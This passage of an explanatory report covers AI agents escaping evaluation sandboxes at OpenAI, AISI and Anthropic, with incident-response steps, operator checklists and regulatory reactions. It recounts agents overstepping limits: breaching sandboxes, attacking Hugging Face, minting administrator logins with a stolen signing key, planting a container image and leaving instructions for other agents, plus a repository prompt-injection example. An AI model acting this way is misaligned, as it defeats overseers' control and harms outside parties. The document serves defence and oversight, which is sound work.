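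Now that the package server is gone, OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that sandboxes can reach, so that agents can't use one of them as an easier way out. High-risk workloads can't have direct or indirect internet access, but some are allowed to use a service that holds cached copies of web pages. Other research workloads can have that service fetch live pages if OpenAI approves their case. The cache is now the main concern among the shared services, because agents misused an earlier version of it in May.

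A secure design can also develop gaps over time. OpenAI says this often happens by accident, through several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. It therefore wants its own models to attack the environment continuously and check that the important limits still hold. In August, OpenAI was still developing the automated tools for this, and its existing security teams were making the first assessments.

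Anthropic had started earlier, in April, when it gave security priority over other work, including research where necessary, because its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and cut the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights or customer data. Internal services must now verify each other's identity before they communicate. Anthropic also retired some shared services and added sensors to its machines. It uses unreleased models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes.

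That effort missed evaluations, especially those that other organisations ran. A company can harden its clusters thoroughly and still be exposed through a supplier, as Anthropic was through Irregular.

Anthropic later searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations for escapes. In evaluations that used its own sandbox tools, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had exploited configuration mistakes, but none of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox. For Anthropic, checking the configuration before each run therefore seems more useful than strengthening the sandbox. OpenAI needs to do both, because its agents broke through barriers that were working.

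### After an alarm

After stopping a run, responders have to work out what the agents did and what they left behind. OpenAI's guide suggests judging severity by what changed, what is still active and whether other agents may be exposed. It also suggests limiting automated systems to containment steps that people have approved in advance, and leaving serious or ambiguous cases to human responders.

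#### Preserve, then remove

Responders need to copy disks, logs and any files the agents stored elsewhere before they delete anything. OpenAI found Hugging Face's credentials because it had preserved files from an outside account that the agents had used. If OpenAI had wiped the account, connecting the two investigations might have taken much longer.

The originals also have to be removed, and evidence should be stored where no agent can reach it. The stolen signing key that agents reused on 19 July was still in a part of the package server that anyone in the environment could read, along with code for using it.

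#### Revoke credentials

Cancelling the agents' existing logins wouldn't have been enough in that case. The agents had the key that signs logins, so they could make new administrator logins at any time without keeping any hidden software running. Responders have to replace the signing key as well as the logins.

Responders also have to find what the agents created. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts and shut down six groups of containers that agents had set up. They disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages on the package server.

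#### Rebuild

OpenAI reinstalled the machines it knew agents had compromised and began a full rebuild of the affected cluster, including its database and storage. This went much further than its clean-up in early July.

Rebuilding a machine from a compromised source can compromise it again. Starting on 9 July, agents got the package server to store their own container image under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload had used the image, but anyone who rebuilt a test machine from that server might have unknowingly installed the agents' software.

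#### Notify the people affected

OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials before OpenAI had established that its own agents were behind the attack. That was the right order, because a victim can cancel a key without knowing who stole it. OpenAI also reported the flaws in the package server to JFrog, whose other customers might have had the same flaws.

Before publishing its report, AISI told GitHub what its agents had done. The two worked together to remove what the agents had left on the site and to notify the users the agents had dealt with. Some of the material left on the site included instructions for other agents, so leaving it online would have been a risk.

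An operator should also search earlier runs for the same behaviour, as AISI is doing. When Anthropic published its first three cases, it encouraged other laboratories to do similar reviews.

#### Decide who may approve a restart

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it, and moved the weights to restricted storage. Two weeks after the incident came to light, it still had ExploitGym switched off and did not automatically clear lower-risk hacking tests to resume. Each workload must now meet its own conditions for prompts, network limits, monitoring and review before it can restart.

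OpenAI says its new response plan will specify who can pause work, notify victims and approve a restart, but its August report doesn't name the role with this authority. An internal group of safety leaders reviews the repairs, and a board committee oversees them. The person who approves a restart probably shouldn't be on the team waiting for the results. That person also needs the full record, which OpenAI's leaders didn't have before the restart on 7 July.

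### Two worked routines

Suppose a ten-person software company has one coding agent, which fixes bugs in a private repository during working hours. The agent runs in a small virtual machine that contains the repository and a single credential, a token that lets the agent propose changes but not merge them. One developer is responsible for the agent, and a colleague takes over when that developer is away.

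A second team has to run a new model through a hacking test 1,000 times, at 200 runs a day from Monday to Friday, with the model's filters against hacking switched off.

| | One coding agent | 1,000 evaluation runs |
|---|---|---|
| Before starting | Check the network limits and the token's permissions; practise stopping the agent and revoking the token | Check the seal; hold the supervised escape test; run known solutions; review the scope in every prompt; name the people on call |
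| Each day | Read every proposed change before merging it; look at blocked connections; switch the agent off in the evening | Repeat the seal check; read every flagged run and ten random others; look for anything runs have written to shared services; cancel the day's credentials |
| Each week | Repeat the network check; see whether any connected tool has gained new powers; install updates | Stage an alert without warning and time the response; review tasks that nobody solved; repeat the escape test if anything has changed |
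| At the end | Revoke the token and delete the virtual machine | Store the records out of agents' reach; delete the sandboxes; confirm that no copy is still running |

The company's routine might take ten minutes a day, not counting code review, which somebody should do anyway. Reviewers should look hardest at new packages and altered tests. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a repository contains text instructing the agent to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. The repository's rules should block both changes, and because the agent can't merge its work, a bad change remains a proposal. The company could plant a harmless version of this text every few months to test the rules.

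The weekly check of connected tools is easy to skip, but tools can change after the company approves them. An update may give a read-only tool the ability to change records, and the agent can then use that ability unless someone blocks it.

The evaluation team should begin on Monday with about 20 runs while someone watches. If a fault affects one run in ten, this batch has an 88 per cent chance of revealing it before the other 980 start. The chance is only 18 per cent for a fault that affects one run in 100, so the live monitor has to stay on all week. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless runs would raise about one false alarm in the whole evaluation, so the team can let the monitor end runs automatically.

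The small company can leave out several steps that the evaluation team needs.

| Step it can omit | Why | When to add it |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised escape test | The agent keeps its product safeguards, and nobody asks it to attack anything | The company builds its own sandbox or switches safeguards off |
| A known solution for each task | No score rewards the agent for cheating, and a person can accept "I couldn't fix it" | The company starts to train or score agents |
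| A second network layer | The machine holds one repository and a narrow token | The agent gets access to customer data or live systems |
| A custom live monitor | The sandbox, the product's own reviewing model and the developer who reads the change already cover most of the risk | The agent starts to act without anyone reading its work |
| Round-the-clock paging | The agent is off at night | The agent runs overnight |

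It can't safely omit the narrow token or the network check. It also needs to be able to stop the agent and revoke its token as separate steps. PocketOS lost its database, at least temporarily, through a token whose permissions its founder had misunderstood. Checking a token's permissions takes a few minutes.

### Costs and objections

The most obvious drawback is delay. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still awaiting human review at the end of August. During its earlier security effort, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Few organisations could do the same. But most of this effort went into repairing systems that had grown quickly, and the checks before each run take far less work.

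Closed tests are also less realistic, which is why AISI had left the internet open. A model that can't download a tool may look less dangerous than it is. This is a serious objection, because developers use these results to decide what safeguards a model needs. But an open connection can have the opposite effect, because an agent that looks up the answer gets credit for a skill it hasn't shown.

AISI hopes to keep most of the realism by controlling which connections its agents can make. An operator can also supply common tools inside the sandbox and allow open internet access in a few constantly supervised runs. Neither AISI nor Anthropic has published a comparison of scores with and without the internet, so the size of the loss is unknown.

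The burden on small testers is harder to address. A university group may have a good test but no spare staff to build nested sandboxes and a live monitor. If only large companies can meet the rules, developers will lose some independent scrutiny. Anthropic says it will refine the rules with its partners. It could also lend small testers a ready-made sandbox and monitor, but they would then depend on the company whose model they were judging. A mistake in the shared environment could also affect them all, as happened with Irregular's. It might be better to lend the tools and let each tester check for itself that the sandbox is isolated.

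### What governments are asking for

All of these measures are voluntary for operators so far. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump published the accord on 29 September. Its terms include independent audits and protections against unintended system access, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

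The companies have since agreed on dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet these deadlines and still have no audit results for years.

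It's uncertain whether the European Union's legal powers cover these cases. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the European Commission was in talks with the two companies by 31 July. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, gained its powers on 2 August. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A lawyer quoted by The Next Web says the office can fine a company merely for refusing such a request or giving misleading answers.

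OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the office judged the documents insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office asks advanced developers, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models can't escape.

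Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The European Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. A fine could reach 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales.

The legal dispute concerns an exemption for research, testing and development of models that aren't yet on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that it's unclear what happens when a model leaves a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately.

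Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that this wasn't enough for legal certainty. If the exemption turns out to be broad, he wants the law changed. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, argues that the Act can't leave a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. Other lawyers think the exemption means the Act doesn't cover testing, Constantin reports. According to the sources Stanciuc cites, the Commission might instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

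The exemption may fit some of the models better than others. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, and only a few of its staff used it. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was already on sale, so OpenAI would find it harder to argue that it was still in development.
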